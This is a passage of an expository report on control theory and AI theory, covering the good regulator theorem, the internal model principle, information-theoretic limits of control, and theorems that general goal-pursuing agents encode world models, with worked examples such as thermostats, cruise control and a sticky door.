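Richard Kennaway disputed this in a 2025 exchange below Harwood's explanation. A thermostat measures Z, so no causal arrow runs from S to R, and Kennaway concluded that the theorem does not apply to any control system that senses the variable it controls. Harwood replied that one can draw the loop as a series of separate moments, with the temperature at each moment affecting the next. Kennaway answered that the arrow would still be missing, because each response would depend on the previous outcome rather than the current disturbance. He also objected that a room thermostat has no time steps, so differential equations describe it better than a chain of moments.

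The disagreement about time steps seems less important than the missing arrow. The first step of the proof improves a regulator by changing its response to one state of the system and leaving its other responses unchanged. A thermostat cannot make that change if two kinds of weather have so far produced the same room temperature, because it cannot tell them apart. The theorem as proved therefore doesn't cover the thermostat.

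Another participant in the exchange pointed out that some controllers do not measure their outcomes, such as a robot that works out its position by counting the turns of its wheels. Kennaway replied that such a robot controls its estimated position, and that its real position will drift away from the estimate if the wheels slip. So some controllers are closer to Conant and Ashby's setup, but feedback controllers in general are not. Error control can also be precise, as in Kennaway's example of a commercial temperature controller that senses only the temperature it is controlling.

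### A memory for tasks not yet known

Wentworth repairs the theorem in stages. In the first, the regulator sees some input X from which it could work out S, instead of seeing S directly. The simplest optimal regulator's response is still a function of S. This result is no longer trivial, because the regulator must ignore any differences in X that have no bearing on S. If a weather report reaches the building sometimes in English and sometimes in French, the regulator must respond to both versions in the same way.

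Next, Wentworth allows X to leave some doubt about S, and has the regulator maximise expected utility, the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The response then depends only on the *posterior*, the probabilities of the system's possible states given what the regulator has observed. This argument treats each input separately, so it doesn't carry over directly to minimising entropy. Entropy depends on the whole distribution of outcomes, so the best response to one input can depend on the responses to others. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) later dealt with that case.

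Both results show only that the regulator behaves as if it estimated the state and then acted on the estimate. It could still use a lookup table to go straight from input to response. Wentworth's last stage is meant to rule this out by adding a memory. The regulator receives X and stores some information about it, M. It then receives a second input, Y, which determines which of many tasks, or "games", it faces, and it chooses a response using only M and Y.

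For example, suppose a program reads a barometer in the morning and can buy a ticket that evening that pays £1 if it rains the next day. The barometer has four possible readings. One means an 80 per cent chance of rain, two mean 50 per cent, and one means 20 per cent. If the ticket always costs 40p, the program needs to store only one bit in the morning, "buy" or "don't buy". If the price may turn out to be either 40p or 60p, the program should buy at both prices when the chance of rain is 80 per cent, only at 40p when it is 50 per cent, and at neither when it is 20 per cent. Its memory must therefore distinguish three cases, which takes more than one bit. A program that stores no more than it needs will treat the two 50 per cent readings as the same.

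The general proof follows the same lines. If two observations lead to the same posterior, the same plan is best after both, so storing the difference between them would waste memory. If they lead to different posteriors, and some later task calls for different responses, the memory must keep them apart. The contents of memory therefore correspond one to one with the posteriors. Wentworth gives four conditions for this:

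- The regulator makes optimal decisions, in the sense of maximising expected utility.
- Information arrives in more than one stage, and the regulator has to keep what it learned earlier until it decides.
- Storing information is costly, so the regulator keeps as little as it can without making worse decisions.
- Later information selects among enough different tasks. For any two different posteriors, at least one task must have different best responses.

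This result is much better than the original because it concerns something inside the regulator that affects what it does. If someone changed the contents of the program's memory, it would buy different tickets. However, the conditions are demanding. A program with plenty of spare memory could store the barometer reading itself and work out the chance of rain only when needed, or never.

The theorem also doesn't specify what form the memory takes. The program could store "50 per cent" or "buy at 40p only". These correspond one to one, so both satisfy the theorem, although "buy at 40p only" looks like a line from a lookup table. With a hundred possible prices, a single probability would be more convenient than a hundred answers, but the proof depends only on what information is stored.

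In this report's terms, Wentworth's M is usually a state representation and need not include a transition function. It could include one if S covered facts about how the world responds to actions, such as which door in the ring of rooms is locked, and the later tasks depended on those facts. A theorem by Richens and colleagues about agents that pursue many goals also uses many possible tasks to reveal what an agent must know.

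### An integrator on a hill

In the mid-1970s, the control theorists Francis and Wonham developed a different result, the *internal model principle*. It states that, under certain conditions, a controller can cancel a disturbance perfectly only if it contains a copy of the dynamics that generate the disturbance. This principle does apply to regulators that act on the error. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) describes it as the rigorous counterpart in modern control theory of Conant and Ashby's slogan.

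The cruise control described earlier, which followed the rule o = c(r − p), settled at 98 km/h on a hill when its target was 100. An *integrator* removes this last error. It is a part, q, that adds up the error over time:

o = c(r − p) + q, where dq/dt = i(r − p),

and i is a positive constant. While the car is too slow, q keeps growing and the throttle keeps opening. The system can settle only when q stops changing, which requires the error to be exactly zero. If the engine's response, k, is 0.1, this happens when q reaches 10, because 0.1 × 10 cancels the hill's effect of −1. The car then travels at 100 km/h.

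A perfect controller needs such a part because, once the error is zero, the error signal no longer carries any information about the hill, and the controller must keep generating the extra throttle itself. For a constant disturbance, it needs a part whose output stays constant when its input is zero, such as an integrator. On a road that rises and falls in a regular wave, it would need an oscillator with the same frequency as the hills.

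A designer who knew about the hill in advance could omit the integrator and add 10 to the throttle. But if the engine's response were 0.12 instead of 0.1, the car would settle at about 100.3 km/h. With the integrator, q would fall to about 8.3 and the error would still vanish. The principle concerns *robust* regulation, which works even when the plant differs somewhat from what the designer expected. *Robust Regulation of MIMO systems* (2017) proves a version for systems with several inputs and outputs, in which the controller must include all the unstable dynamics of whatever generates the signals. The requirement holds even without disturbances if the controller has to follow a changing target.

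*Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For* gives a short derivation for linear systems, in which effects are proportional to their causes and add up. For a constant target r, the error settles at r/(1 + L), where L is the amount by which the controller and the plant together amplify a constant signal, so the error can reach zero only if L is infinite. An integrator makes L infinite because its output grows without limit while any error remains. The post describes the principle as nearly trivial because the proof shows only that two ways of "containing a model" are equivalent.

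That may be unfair to the engineers, because they can use the result to decide what to build. But the internal model here, the integrator, matches the behaviour of the hill and not that of the car. The number k appears nowhere in it, so nobody could use it to find out how the car would respond to a wider throttle. The integrator resembles Kelvin's tide predictor in this respect, though its forecast is even simpler, that the hill will go on as it is.

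The principle is also limited in scope. The original proof is for linear systems, and Ruffini notes that no complete equivalent with the same guarantees is generally available for nonlinear ones. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) sets out the assumptions behind a more general version by Hepburn and Wonham, and finds one of them "rather difficult to motivate". The principle also applies only when regulation is perfect, at least in the long run. Without an integrator, the car would still reach 99.8 km/h on the same hill if c were ten times as large, which is close enough for most drivers.

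### Bicycle springs and rocks

Thobani accepts the mathematics of the internal model principle but argues that its definition of an internal model is too permissive. The criticism concerns a general version, published by Wonham in 2018, that is not restricted to linear systems. This version makes four assumptions. The states of the controller and plant are functions of the environment's state. The full history of the controller's states determines the environment's initial state. The system reaches a set of good states and stays there. While the system is in that set, the controller's next state depends only on its present state.

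From these assumptions, Wonham proves that each state of the environment has its own matching state in the controller. The controller counts as having an internal model because it follows a rule of its own and its states mirror those of the environment. This criterion is stricter than Conant and Ashby's, since it excludes the golfer who always uses the same angle when the environment varies.

Thobani's first counterexample is a bicycle with a suspension spring, riding over bumps that gradually flatten out. The ground under the front wheel is the environment, the frame is the plant and the spring is the controller. Regulation is perfect when the ground is level. Each ground height gives the spring a different length, so if the height follows a definite rule, the length must follow a matching one. The spring therefore meets Wonham's criteria. But it mirrors the ground only because the ground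 is pushing on it, and nobody could take it off the bicycle and use it to predict the road ahead.

We could also require the controller to go on mirroring the environment after the environment has stopped affecting it, but Thobani describes a rock on a beach that would meet this requirement. The waves alternate between high and low. A high first wave throws the rock up the beach, beyond the reach of later waves, while a low one drags it down to the seabed. The rock also contains a natural clock, perhaps from radioactive decay. The rock's position shows how the waves began and the clock shows how much time has passed, so together they determine the height of the present wave. An observer can therefore sort the rock's states into two groups, one for high waves and one for low, that will mirror the sea indefinitely.

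The rock resembles the stone that someone pairs with the planets, but it is a better example because its position depends on the first wave. Thobani argues that nobody could use the rock for prediction, since identifying the groups of clock states would take an infinite list unless the states in each group had something else in common. This is less convincing for waves that simply alternate, because anyone who could tell odd ticks of the clock from even ones could work out the next wave. The stronger part of the objection is that the rock does nothing with the correspondence. Thobani proposes that a real model must make predictions that an agent can use to guide its behaviour.

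The integrator in the cruise control is a less trivial example of a model than the spring or the rock. The controller uses the integrator's value to set the throttle, and if the speed sensor froze at a reading of exactly 100, the integrator would keep supplying the right amount of throttle for as long as the hill lasted. But the criterion is permissive enough that a bicycle spring also meets it, so the theorem doesn't prove that the brain simulates the future.

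### How much a regulator must sense

Another approach is to ask how much information a regulator needs. Touchette and Lloyd (2004) compare controllers that sense the system with controllers that act without sensing it, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*. They first published their main result in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000).

Their simplest example is a single bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, which the controller can either flip or leave alone. A controller that cannot sense the bit cannot make it more predictable, because a flipped random bit is still random. A controller that senses the bit can flip it when it is 1 and leave it when it is 0, so the bit always ends as 0, and one bit of sensed information has removed one bit of entropy.

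The theorem generalises this. Let X be the state before the action, A the action and Y the state afterwards, and let ΔH = H(X) − H(Y) be the reduction in entropy. Then

ΔH ≤ ΔH(max blind) + I(X;A).

Here I(X;A) is the mutual information between the initial state and the action, and ΔH(max blind) is the largest entropy reduction that any blind controller could achieve from any initial distribution of states. If a controller reduces entropy by more than this, its actions must carry an amount of information about the initial state at least equal to the excess.

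The proof considers each action separately. On the occasions when a sensing controller chooses a particular action, a, it has the same effect as a blind controller that always chooses a, acting on a narrower range of initial states. It therefore cannot reduce entropy on those occasions by more than the blind maximum. Averaging over the actions gives H(X|A) − H(Y|A) ≤ ΔH(max blind), where H(X|A) is the entropy of X that remains once the action is known. The result follows because H(Y) is at least as large as H(Y|A), and H(X) − H(X|A) is the mutual information between X and A.

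*Proof Explained*, a guide to the theorem, works through a guessing game. A computer picks one of the 32 strings of five binary digits, and the player enters a string. If the two strings match, the computer outputs 00000. Otherwise it outputs the string it picked. The player wants the output to be as predictable as possible.

With all 32 strings equally likely, the initial entropy is 5 bits. A blind player can do no better than to enter the same string every time, such as 11111, which lowers the entropy only to 4.94 bits. The blind maximum in the theorem is larger because the theorem allows any initial distribution. If the computer instead picks 00000 or 11111 with equal probability, a player who always enters 11111 always gets 00000. This lowers the entropy by 1 bit, which is the blind maximum.

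Now suppose a player sees the first four digits and guesses that the last one is 1. Half the guesses are right, and the entropy of the output falls by 2.17 bits, to 2.83. An observer who knew only the rules and these entropies could conclude that the player's choices carried at least 1.17 bits of information about the computer's string. They actually carry 4 bits, so the bound holds but is loose.

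The observer can tighten the lower bound by changing the test. If the computer picks only strings that end in 1, the same player always guesses correctly and removes all 4 bits of entropy, which raises the lower bound to 3. Changing the rules so that a wrong guess produces a random string other than 00000 stops blind players from reducing the entropy at all. The lower bound is then 4 bits, which is exactly right. Behaviour is therefore better evidence that a player has information in an environment where acting blindly does not work.

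Unlike Conant and Ashby's theorem, this one can apply to a thermostat, because X can be the temperature the thermostat senses before it acts. But the theorem only requires information about the present state to pass through to the action. The player could use a lookup table with sixteen entries, one for each combination of the first four digits. *Proof Explained* lists as an open problem whether a similar result could show that a policy models the environment's dynamics as well as its state. Harwood and colleagues also point out that the theorem considers only entropy reduction over a single time step, whereas their own calculation covers rewards over many steps.

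Ruffini's theorem treats the world and the regulator as two computer programs and compares the world's output when the regulator is on and when it is off. The complexity of an output is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Suppose the regulator reduces this complexity by Δ bits, and knowing the regulator would shorten a description of the world by M bits. Then the probability of any particular pair of world and regulator, given the output, is at most C·2^(M − Δ), where C is a constant. A large reduction is therefore unlikely to come from any particular pair that has little in common.

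This result does not require linear systems or perfect regulation, but it assumes that shorter programs are more probable to begin with. No algorithm can calculate the complexities exactly, so in practice an investigator has to estimate them by compressing data. Ruffini says that the regulator contains a model whenever M is greater than zero, and notes that it need not contain a working copy of the world, so "model" here again means encoded information.

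### Beliefs that an observer supplies

In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove a theorem that applies to every good regulator, including those that sense only part of their surroundings. They point out a problem for Conant and Ashby's theorem: researchers in artificial life, who build and simulate lifelike systems, have produced many agents that perform tasks with no apparent model. Virgo and colleagues reconcile these agents with a regulator theorem by making the model part of an observer's description of the agent.

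They assume that time passes in steps and nothing happens at random. An observer chooses a *good set*, the combinations of agent state and environment state that count as success. The agent is a good regulator if some of these combinations form a *regulating set*, which the agent and environment never leave once they are in it.

A thermostat is a simple example. Suppose the room warms by one degree per step when the heater is on and cools by one degree per step when it is off. The thermostat switches the heater on at 19 degrees or below, switches it off at 22 or above, and otherwise leaves it as it is. Starting from 19 with the heater on, the room warms to 22, cools to 19 and repeats the cycle. The heater is on at 19, 20 and 21 on the way up, and off at 22, 21 and 20 on the way down. These six combinations of temperature and heater state form a regulating set.

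The observer can now treat the heater's setting as a belief. "On" means that the room is at 19, 20 or 21 degrees, and "off" means that it is at 20, 21 or 22. These beliefs change as a reasonable person's would. Someone who knew that the room was at 19, 20 or 21 with the heater on would expect 20, 21 or 22 after the next step. If the thermostat then registers 22 and switches off, the new belief includes the true temperature. If it registers a temperature in between, the person could narrow the possibilities to 20 and 21, while the thermostat's "on" still means 19, 20 or 21. The definition allows an agent to forget information in this way, as long as it does not rule out anything that might be true.

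Virgo and colleagues prove that any good regulator, together with its regulating set, can be interpreted as holding beliefs about its environment, updating them consistently and always believing that its goal is being met. Conversely, any system that can be interpreted this way is a good regulator. The proof is short because the beliefs are the regulating set described in another way, with each state of the agent standing for the environment states that the set pairs with it.

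But the prediction in the example, that a heated room will be one degree warmer, came from the observer's knowledge of the room, not from any calculation in the thermostat. The observer also decides what counts as the agent, what its goal is and which regulating set to use, and a different choice would lead to different beliefs. Virgo and colleagues acknowledge that the observer imposes the model from outside, and they speak of the agent "having" one only as shorthand.

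They use a doorstop to show how little such a model may contain. A doorstop achieves its goal by staying where it is. It has only one state, so it always has the same belief, that the world is somewhere in the regulating set and will still be there at the next step. The set may be very complicated, but its complexity doesn't depend on anything the doorstop does or on any change inside it. A detective who questions witnesses and eliminates suspects is at the other extreme. The detective's internal state changes with the evidence, and an interpretation in terms of beliefs captures what the detective actually knows.

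Many systems fall between the two, and Virgo and colleagues do not offer a way to separate the trivial part of an interpretation from the rest. They do reject the practical advice that Conant and Ashby drew from their theorem. An observer could describe any successful regulator as having a model, but that gives a designer no reason to start by building one.

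## Theorems about agents that pursue many goals

A simple rule is often enough for a regulator, which only has to keep one quantity steady. An agent that can pursue many different goals in the same environment has a harder task. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that anyone with access to such an agent's policy can estimate the probability of every transition in its environment. They conclude that an agent must learn how its world works to become general, however it is built or trained.

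### Goals, depth and failure rate

The theorem assumes the same kind of environment as the ring of four rooms. It has a finite number of states, at least two actions, and a transition function that doesn't change over time. The agent always sees which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. Richens and colleagues use "world model" in the predictive sense, to mean an approximation to the transition function. They explicitly exclude the looser sense, in which a record of the present state would count.

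Each goal consists of conditions that the agent must meet now, at the next step or eventually. For example, a cleaning robot might have to clean the kitchen, then clean the living room, then return to its charger, taking any number of steps over each. This is a sequence of three conditions, so its *depth* is 3. Sequences joined by "or" form a *composite goal*, whose depth is that of its longest sequence. If the order of the rooms doesn't matter, the robot's goal is the sequence above or the same sequence with the rooms swapped.

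The agent is a goal-conditioned policy that always takes the same action given the same history and goal. For every goal of depth n or less, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the highest chance any policy could have, where δ is the agent's *failure rate*. If the best policy would succeed half the time and δ is 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 45 per cent of the time. Richens and colleagues assume nothing else about the agent, such as consistent preferences or a particular architecture.

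They prove that the policy of such an agent determines an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If a transition's probability P is 0.3, the agent's failure rate δ is 0.1 and it can handle goals of depth 101, the estimate of P is within 0.07 of the true value. At a depth of about 10,000, it is within 0.007. An agent with a failure rate of 0.9 gives the same guarantee if it can handle goals about nine times as deep. The bound is less informative for rare events. For a transition that happens once in a thousand tries, the bound at depth 101 and δ = 0.1 is 0.0047, nearly five times the probability itself, so the agent may contain almost no information about how likely that transition is.

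### A sticky door

Suppose the door from D to A in the ring is sticky, so that a clockwise move from D takes the robot to A with probability 0.3 and otherwise leaves it in D. An observer who doesn't know this probability can find it by giving the robot a choice of two tasks. The robot's first move only shows which task it has chosen, clockwise for the first and anticlockwise for the second. In either task, it must then go to D and push the door ten times, coming back whenever it gets through. It succeeds in the first task if the door opens at most k times, and in the second if the door opens more than k times.

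Skill at getting around makes no difference to the robot's chances. There is no time limit and the robot can always get back to D eventually, so its success depends only on how often the door opens. The number of openings, X, follows the binomial distribution for ten tries with probability 0.3:

| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k openings | Better first move |
|---|---|---|---|
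| 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 | anticlockwise |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | anticlockwise |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | anticlockwise |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | clockwise |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | clockwise |

An optimal robot therefore changes its first move when k reaches 3, and the observer estimates the probability as 3/10. This estimate is rough, because any probability between about 0.26 and 0.35 would produce a change at the same k. With a hundred pushes, the change comes at k = 30, which narrows the range to about 0.296 to 0.306. Ten pushes make a goal of depth 21, since each push takes two conditions (reach D and push, then get the required result) and the first move adds one. The observer can repeat the procedure for every state, action and next state to recover the whole transition function. A constant policy, which Conant and Ashby's theorem allowed, fails here because either first move is wrong for some values of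 k.

The result is less precise for a less capable robot. A robot with a failure rate of 0.4 may choose any task whose chance of success is at least 60 per cent of the better task's. At k = 2, the worse task's chance is 0.38 and the better task's is 0.62. Since 0.38 is just over 60 per cent of 0.62, this robot might change its first move at either k = 2 or k = 3. The 1 − δ in the error bound accounts for this imprecision.

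The observer gets all the information from the robot's first moves, which it makes before pushing the door.

### Reading a model out of an agent that has one

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of this procedure, in which the agent chose between getting a run of successes and getting a run of failures. The environment was randomly generated, with 20 states and 5 actions, and each action had at most five possible results in any state. They trained ten agents at each amount of experience, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 random moves. For goals with runs of up to 50, the mean error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. More experienced agents could also handle deeper goals, and the error fell roughly as n^(−1/2), where n is the greatest depth at which an agent's average failure rate stayed at or below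 0.04.

Every agent in the experiment failed completely at some goals, so its worst-case failure rate was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing about it. The procedure still worked, which suggests that a low average failure rate may often be enough.

However, each agent had used its random moves to estimate a transition function, and it chose its actions by planning with that estimate. The recovery procedure used only the agent's choices. The experiment therefore confirms that an observer can recover a model from the choices of an agent that plans with one. It doesn't show whether this would work for an agent trained by a model-free method.

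Longer runs also stopped helping after a while. For the agents with 500 moves of experience, the error was 0.157 for runs of up to 50 and still 0.155 for runs of up to 600. By then the procedure had probably recovered the agent's own estimate, which was poor. Richens and colleagues show that the same procedure recovers an agent's model, true or not, if the agent does well by the standards of that model.

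### One step ahead, or one reward

The error bound is uninformative for goals of depth 1, so Richens and colleagues prove a separate theorem about agents with only immediate goals. Each goal is for the next state to be in some chosen set, and the agent picks the best action for every such set. They show that the agent's policy implies no bound on any single transition probability.

A robot in A whose goal is to be in B at the next step moves clockwise. An observer can infer that clockwise is at least as likely as anticlockwise to lead to B, but the chance could be 0.9 or 0.0001. In the proof, Richens and colleagues consider a world in which every action has the same effect. All policies are equally good there, so the agent's policy is optimal whatever the probabilities are. The argument does not require exact ties. Someone could blend a world of this kind with a tiny share of the real one,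 and the agent's best actions would stay the same, while the chosen probability could be almost anything.

The myopic agent still reveals how its actions compare with one another. The formula that Harwood and colleagues derived for a policy optimal for one reward puts the information in these comparisons at n log₂ m bits, where n is the number of states and m the number of actions. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions gives 20 × log₂ 5, or about 46 bits. Its transition function has 20 × 5 × 19 = 1,900 free probabilities, each a real number that would take infinitely many bits to specify exactly. The optimal policy for a different reward would add at most another 46 bits.

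These 46 bits are there even if the agent maximises its reward over a single step, provided that it might start in any state. This is consistent with the theorem about immediate goals, because learning which of five actions is best in each of twenty states rules out most possible worlds but still allows every individual probability to take nearly any value. Deep goals reveal more because they make the agent compare a probability with a series of known fractions, instead of only comparing one action with another as immediate goals do.

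Harwood and colleagues chose rewards partly because they found the composite goals unnatural, and a single reward is closer to how people usually train agents. Their result suggests that the theorem of Richens and colleagues depends on the agent being general, since an agent that does one thing perfectly may carry very little information about its world.

### Agents that choose at random or cannot see

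Several papers from 2026 relax the original assumptions. One concern was that an agent might avoid learning the odds by acting randomly. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, shows that on goals like the sticky door this is possible only with a failure rate of one half or more. A robot that tosses a coin for its first move succeeds half the time whatever k is. Since no robot can do better than always succeeding, the coin-tosser's failure rate is at most one half, even though it knows nothing about the door. A robot with a lower failure rate has to favour the better task whenever the two chances are far enough apart. An observer who knows how often it makes each first move can therefore estimate P from the value of k at which its preference changes. This estimate is less accurate than the one for a robot that doesn't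 choose at random. For P = 0.3, δ = 0.1 and 50 attempts, the guaranteed error is about 0.11 instead of 0.07.

Cifuentes also reduces the number of goals the agent must handle. "At most three openings in ten pushes" is 176 different sequences joined by "or", one for each pattern of openings and failures. Cifuentes uses goals with only two sequences. For example, the robot might choose between getting through the sticky door on its first push and failing on each of its first three. The chances are 0.3 and 0.7³ = 0.343, so it prefers the three failures. It does not prefer four failures, which have a chance of 0.24. An observer can work out from these two choices that the probability of a push opening the door lies between 0.276 and 0.318. With longer runs, the error shrinks in proportion to log n / n, which is eventually faster than the original 1/√n.

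Cifuentes shows that the theorem for random policies holds even when the agent sees only part of the state, or none of it. A robot in darkness can satisfy the conditions because the goals refer to the actual rooms and have no time limit. If the robot wanders at random, it will eventually have pushed the sticky door ten times, and it may succeed without ever finding out. Only the first move requires knowledge. Cifuentes points out that the result would fail if the goals referred to what the robot observes and everything looked the same to it, and might also fail if speed mattered.

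*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) seems to handle hidden states more naturally. Before taking a given series of actions, the agent bets on what it will observe afterwards. If it can only bet for or against an outcome, even perfect betting shows only whether the outcome's probability is above or below one half. Nayebi constructs pairs of four-state worlds in which the best bets are all the same but the probabilities differ. Offering the agent a choice between the bet and a lottery with a known chance solves this problem, much as changing the price of the rain ticket did in Wentworth's theorem. With K evenly spaced lotteries, the mean squared error of the recovered probabilities is at most 2δ̄ + 1/(4K²), where δ̄ is the agent's average failure rate. Ten lotteries and perfect betting give a typical error of at most 0.05.

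Nayebi also proves a result about the agent's memory. Suppose two histories end with the same observation, but one calls for a confident bet that a door will open and the other for a confident bet that it won't. An agent whose memory is the same after both histories must often bet badly after at least one of them. So if an agent rarely bets badly on such pairs, its memory must differ between the two histories in most pairs. This result concerns the agent's internal state and doesn't require optimal behaviour. But, as in Wentworth's theorem, the agent need not be able to use its memory to simulate what happens next.

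Nayebi assumes only a low average failure rate, which is much easier to believe of a real agent than a low worst-case rate. But the resulting accuracy is also only averaged over transitions. In an environment with 20 states, the probabilities for each action in each state add up to 1, so the mean transition probability is 0.05. An observer who guessed zero for every transition would therefore have a mean error of only 0.05. In a large world, a small mean error doesn't show that an agent knows the few transitions that matter.

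Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, show that an agent that is optimal for a rich enough set of goals must encode a model that predicts its observations. They assume that an observer can reset the environment, recreate the same history and query the agent again. The result allows for imperfect resets, which add a small error.

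### Agents that are good at some things

Real agents are good at some tasks and bad at others. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, prove that this is unavoidable for any less than optimal agent that responds only to its present state and goal. Whatever failure rate below 1 someone proposes, such an agent will exceed it on some sufficiently deep goal. They therefore test one transition at a time and draw conclusions only about those on which the agent does well. For these, the error is at most

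1/(2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P)/(1 − 2δ),

which is a tighter limit than the original one when δ is small and the goals are only moderately deep. In one comparison at n = 100, it guaranteed an error of 0.67 percentage points where the original bound allowed 5.31.

Lu and colleagues also tried the method in a maze with 625 cells. They placed a key and a door at transitions that had passed the test, and a pen and paper at transitions that had failed it. The agent reliably fetched the key and unlocked the door by a nearly optimal route. When its task was to write on the paper, it wandered and often got stuck in loops. This agent also planned with an explicit model, so its failures presumably came from badly estimated parts of the model.

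The test needs a good independent estimate of the true probability, so it can check what an agent knows but cannot discover facts about the world. Lu and colleagues show that if an agent performs badly on a set of goals, one can always construct a false world in which the same behaviour would count as good. An observer therefore needs some outside check that the agent is competent before inferring the world from its behaviour.

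### When the environment changes

All of these theorems assume that the transition function never changes. In an earlier paper, *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (2024), Richens and Everitt proved that an agent able to adapt to a large enough range of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of it. A causal model represents which variables affect which others.

A transition function does not contain all the causal knowledge an agent needs to adapt to changes in its environment. Suppose a robot works in a building where each door has a lamp over it that is on exactly when the door is locked. The transition function gives the probability that the lamp will be on and the door locked after any action, which is enough for the robot to plan. But these probabilities would be the same whether the lock switched on the lamp or the current through the lamp held the lock shut.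 If somebody removes the bulb, the door stays locked in the first case and unlocks in the second, so a robot that copes with such changes has to know which case it is in. Richens and colleagues conclude from such cases that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

Nayebi points out that a transition function also leaves out what would have happened on a particular occasion if the agent had acted differently. Suppose the robot pushes a sticky door gently and the door stays shut. Even if the robot knows exactly how often gentle and hard pushes succeed, it can't tell from those figures whether a hard push would have worked that time.

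### A table with a row for every goal

The theorem of Richens and colleagues covers any policy, including a lookup table. For the sticky door with ten pushes, such a table needs a first move for each value of k from 0 to 9. The correct move is "anticlockwise" for k from 0 to 2 and "clockwise" for k from 3 to 9. The table stores the probability 0.3 as the position where the entries change, but no part of it can be run to show what follows a clockwise move in D.

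The recovery procedure is the same for every environment, and its only information about the environment is the policy, so the figure of 0.3 must come from the table. In the example of the stone and the planets, by contrast, the observer supplied the model. The result is also stronger than the theorem by Virgo and colleagues, in which the observer had to know how the room responded to the heater. As Richens and colleagues say themselves, their theorem shows that the policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent plans with it or uses it in any other particular way. The abstract of the conference version, Richens, Everitt and Abel's *General agents need world models* (2025), also claims that a world model can be extracted from the policy, though the title is easy to read as a claim about use.

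A defender of the stronger reading can reply that no real agent could store such a table. The forum post *What Environment Properties Select Agents for World Modeling* grants that an infinite lookup table is imaginable but points out that real systems have limited memory. In the four-room ring there are about 590,000 ways to write a sequence of depth 2. Any selection of these can be joined by "or", so the number of composite goals has more than 177,000 digits, although many of these goals are equivalent. Cifuentes notes that the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. An agent that could handle all of them would have to work out its answers from something much smaller, and a transition function with a planner is an obvious candidate.

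This is a good reason to expect a predictive model in a very general agent, but it isn't part of the proof. The proof uses only a small selection of the goals. Nayebi puts the number used at about n × m × (number of states)², where n is the number of attempts and m the number of actions. For the ring with ten attempts this is 320. For 20 states, 5 actions and 50 attempts it is 100,000, which would fit on a cheap memory chip. Once in the right room, the robot needs only a simple rule for getting back to the door. So a table that passes every test in the proof is practical, and the tests cannot distinguish it from a planner.

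Changing the environment might distinguish a planner from a table. In the discussion of another forum post, *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, one participant compares a program that relies on a single exploit with an agent that has a world model and can plan. The program steers the world only until somebody patches the exploit, while the agent could look for another. Similarly, if someone oiled the sticky door, all the table's entries for it would be out of date, but a planner would need to correct only one number.

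It is also unclear how much success at the chosen goals proves, because these composite goals come close to being direct questions about the transition function. A robot that can say, for every k, whether a door will open more than k times in ten knows how often the door opens. Cifuentes's robot in the dark shows that the goals require almost no other ability. Richens and colleagues expect that many other sets of tasks would also be sufficient, and they give a more ordinary example. A maintenance robot can either try to repair a machine itself or go and find an engineer, and the better option depends on its chances of success at each. Their expectation is plausible, but one such choice provides only one comparison. Nobody has yet shown that the tasks people actually give to robots provide enough comparisons to determine a whole transition function.

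The theorem also depends on the robot having to choose before it tries the door. If the robot could first push the door a hundred times and count how often it opened, it could start out knowing nothing about the door. It would have to remember the count, but Brooks's advice to use the world as its own model would have worked up to that point. The theorem applies to agents that must get things right without practice. Richens and colleagues suggest that an animal might be in this position if a failed attempt could kill it.

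### Is there a way round learning the world?

Richens and colleagues also conclude that training an agent to be general in this sense is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its environment, whether or not the agent plans. An agent might only look up its actions in a table, but the right entries for a door that opens three times in ten are wrong for one that opens six times in ten. Whatever filled in the table, whether an engineer, natural selection or a training program, had to get that information from the world. Where an environment's dynamics are too complicated to learn, no agent can be reliably general over long tasks. Richens and colleagues argue that this removes a main attraction of model-free methods, the hope of avoiding the difficulties of learning a model.

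This seems right about information but not necessarily about methods. A model-free learner could correct each entry in the table by trial and error, without ever estimating how often the door opens, and end up with exactly the same table. It would probably need far more practice, because it would have to learn ten entries separately even though they all follow from one number. This argument about efficiency would be weaker where practice takes little time, as in a fast simulator.

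Richens and colleagues infer that a trained network must encode the world model in its internal activity, since its choices depend on that activity. This is true of its activity across all the goals taken together, but during any one task the activity only has to produce one choice, such as "clockwise" when k is 3. The probability of 0.3 appears only in the pattern of choices across different values of k. It must be implicit in the network's fixed weights, but an investigator might not find it in the activity during a single task.

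## Robots built to act without a model

One way to find out whether a task needs a predictive model is to build a machine without one and see whether it succeeds. A single success shows that the task can be done without a model. This argument depends on knowing what is inside the machine, so the clearest cases are machines whose designers chose every part.

### Two sensors and two wheels

In his 1984 book *Vehicles*, the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg described a series of imaginary machines. One of the simplest has a light sensor on each side of its front and a separate motor for each of its two wheels. Each sensor is wired to the motor on the opposite side. The more light a sensor detects, the faster that motor turns.

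Suppose a lamp stands ahead and to the left, so that the left sensor reads 6 and the right sensor reads 4. If each reading sets the speed of the opposite wheel in centimetres per second, the right wheel moves at 6 and the left at 4. With the wheels 10 centimetres apart, the vehicle turns left at about 11 degrees a second. Once it faces the lamp, the readings are equal and it drives straight, speeding up until it hits the lamp. If someone moves the lamp, the vehicle turns towards the new position. If each sensor were wired to the wheel on its own side, the vehicle would turn away from the lamp.

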